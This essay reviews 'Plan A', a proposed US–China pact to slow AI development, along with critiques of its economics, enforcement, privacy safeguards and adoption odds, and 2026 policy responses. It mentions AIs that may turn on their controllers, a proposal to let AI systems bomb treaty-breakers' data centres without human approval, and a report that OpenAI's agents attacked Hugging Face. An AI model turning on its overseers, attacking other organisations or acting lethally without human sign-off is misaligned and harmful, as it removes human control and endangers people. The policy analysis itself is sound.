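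Even during the slowdown, the economy would roughly double each year, and the countries would cap growth at that rate so that neither could outgrow the other. Americans who lost their jobs would live on a citizens' dividend, which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. He says the dividend is pegged to computing power, but on the team's figures computing power grows only about eightfold in those two years, so something else must account for the rest of the 64-fold increase. The dividend matters less to the plan than the pause does. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi finds the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if the effects were much smaller.

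### Whether the deal would hold

Plan A's worst danger comes from a decade of building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times more computing power by 2033 than in 2030, and 10,000 times more by 2040. The team estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also know of algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, and a cheat could start using them at once.

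The team proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States puts nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from the other country. If either side cheats, the other destroys its data centres, and both return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

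Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation, but under Plan A the country enforcing the deal is the one that has to attack, so fear of retaliation would discourage enforcement. China would have a particular reason to hold back, because in 2040 it would have over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides lost their exposed data centres and fell back on their reserves. Enforcement would also mean bombing the factories and robots that by then made up most of the economy.

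He suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, with no human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but false alarms are likely and would then be disastrous. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and the discussion beneath it point out that radar can show missiles in the air, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project would probably consist of experts disagreeing.

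Davidson leans towards starting with a ban on new chip factories and data centres and letting AI improve slowly through better software, though he is unsure whether this is safer than Plan A. Software leaks to secret projects more easily, and it may lead sooner to AIs whose reasoning people can't read. The best reason to start with software is his argument that governments could later switch to Plan A by building more chips, while switching the other way would mean destroying factories that everyone had come to depend on.

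Friedman cites the authors' estimate of a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At the same yearly rate, the chance of it avoiding both from 2029 to 2040 would be slightly below 50%.

### Whether anyone would sign it

Alexander argues that China would accept the deal because it is losing the race and an enforced tie is better than defeat. Friedman replies that the same terms make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Davidson, who sympathises with the plan, also worries that if the deal broke down, China would be level with the United States on algorithms and much closer on chips. Kokotajlo answers that the leader is in danger too, because its own AIs may turn on it and whoever controls them could end its democracy. The plan therefore depends on persuading an American president that misalignment is a serious risk.

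*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite doubt, that China may not think it is losing. The critique puts the American lead at about eight months and lists industries where China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to learn on the job, regulators disagree about whether it is safe, and the two presidents argue until they agree to ban it. Governments would hesitate to make their economies hostage to each other if disputes were settled this way. One of the plan's authors replied that they had left the rules loose on purpose, would welcome a better design, and thought even this arrangement improved on the present one.

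Another objection is that the plan threatens privacy. Inspectors need to see what the chips are doing, and according to the critique, this could let governments read nearly everything people ask AIs. The plan allows companies to run some services without keeping records, but the strictest form of that protection covers at most 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, a millionth of the 100 billion allowed for unprotected use. The author replied that the plan would still work with far more protected use, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies held all the best AIs. A commenter answered that governments able to enforce the plan could just as easily agree to drop the protections. The commenter's point is hard to rebut, since the plan has strong penalties for cheating on chips but none for spying on citizens.

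The team doesn't claim that adoption is likely. Rodriguez and Cox give the team's odds as 5–20%, and Friedman gives 3–15%. Larsen wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that no rival proposal, including Aschenbrenner's and that of Hendrycks and his co-authors, had been worked out in as much detail. Working out the details exposes problems, as Davidson's figures show, but Friedman is right that a story that assumes a determined president doesn't test the hardest step.

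Some of the plan's admirers want to go further. According to Zvi, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told readers he doubted the plan would work as written, but thought it might produce evidence that would convince leaders to shut down superintelligence development altogether. The AI Futures Project sympathises with a shutdown but expects that one would collapse, and that secret projects would gain ground the longer it lasted.

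### What governments and companies did in 2026

Two months after Plan A came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

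On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. Four days later, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described the accord as self-policing, and no law enforces it. Trump had said days earlier that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

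These steps fall far short of a government AGI project or Plan A. Outside evaluators would see part of what Plan A makes public, but no company agreed to publish its training methods, and the dialogue with China doesn't limit anyone's computing power. The steps look more like the hotlines, shared notifications and narrow obligations that Friedman recommends starting with. They don't show that the scenarios influenced anyone, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave companies and governments reason enough to act.

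### If AGI comes in 2035 or later

Zvi thinks anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A and say so. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only some useful inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

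Signing too early would also weaken Plan A by its own estimates. If the two countries signed in 2029 and AGI would not otherwise have come until 2035, the deal would have about a one-in-three chance of failing before it was needed, at the failure rate Plan A estimates. The period in which a secret project could catch up would also start too early. The government project has a similar problem. A secret programme founded in 2027 would have to keep its lead for eight years or more while its algorithms leaked and its chips wore out, although its power stations and grid connections would still be useful.

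Lifland concentrates on early dates because he thinks a slow takeoff would leave time to act later. That justifies preparing for a fast one, but only with measures that have few downsides if it doesn't come. Several of the proposals meet that condition. Whistleblower protection, better security, expertise in government and research on verifying what chips are doing would all be worth having in 2035, and Friedman supports the last two despite his objections to the plan as a whole. In July 2026, Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* brought together 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations to look for steps worth taking in 2026 under two very different futures.

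Kokotajlo's limit on research computing is harder to judge. If automated research is about to accelerate out of control, reserving 80% of the chips for customers would slow the process that creates the danger. But if AGI is ten years away, the same rule would hold back ordinary improvements in AI, including work on making it reliable, with little gain in safety.
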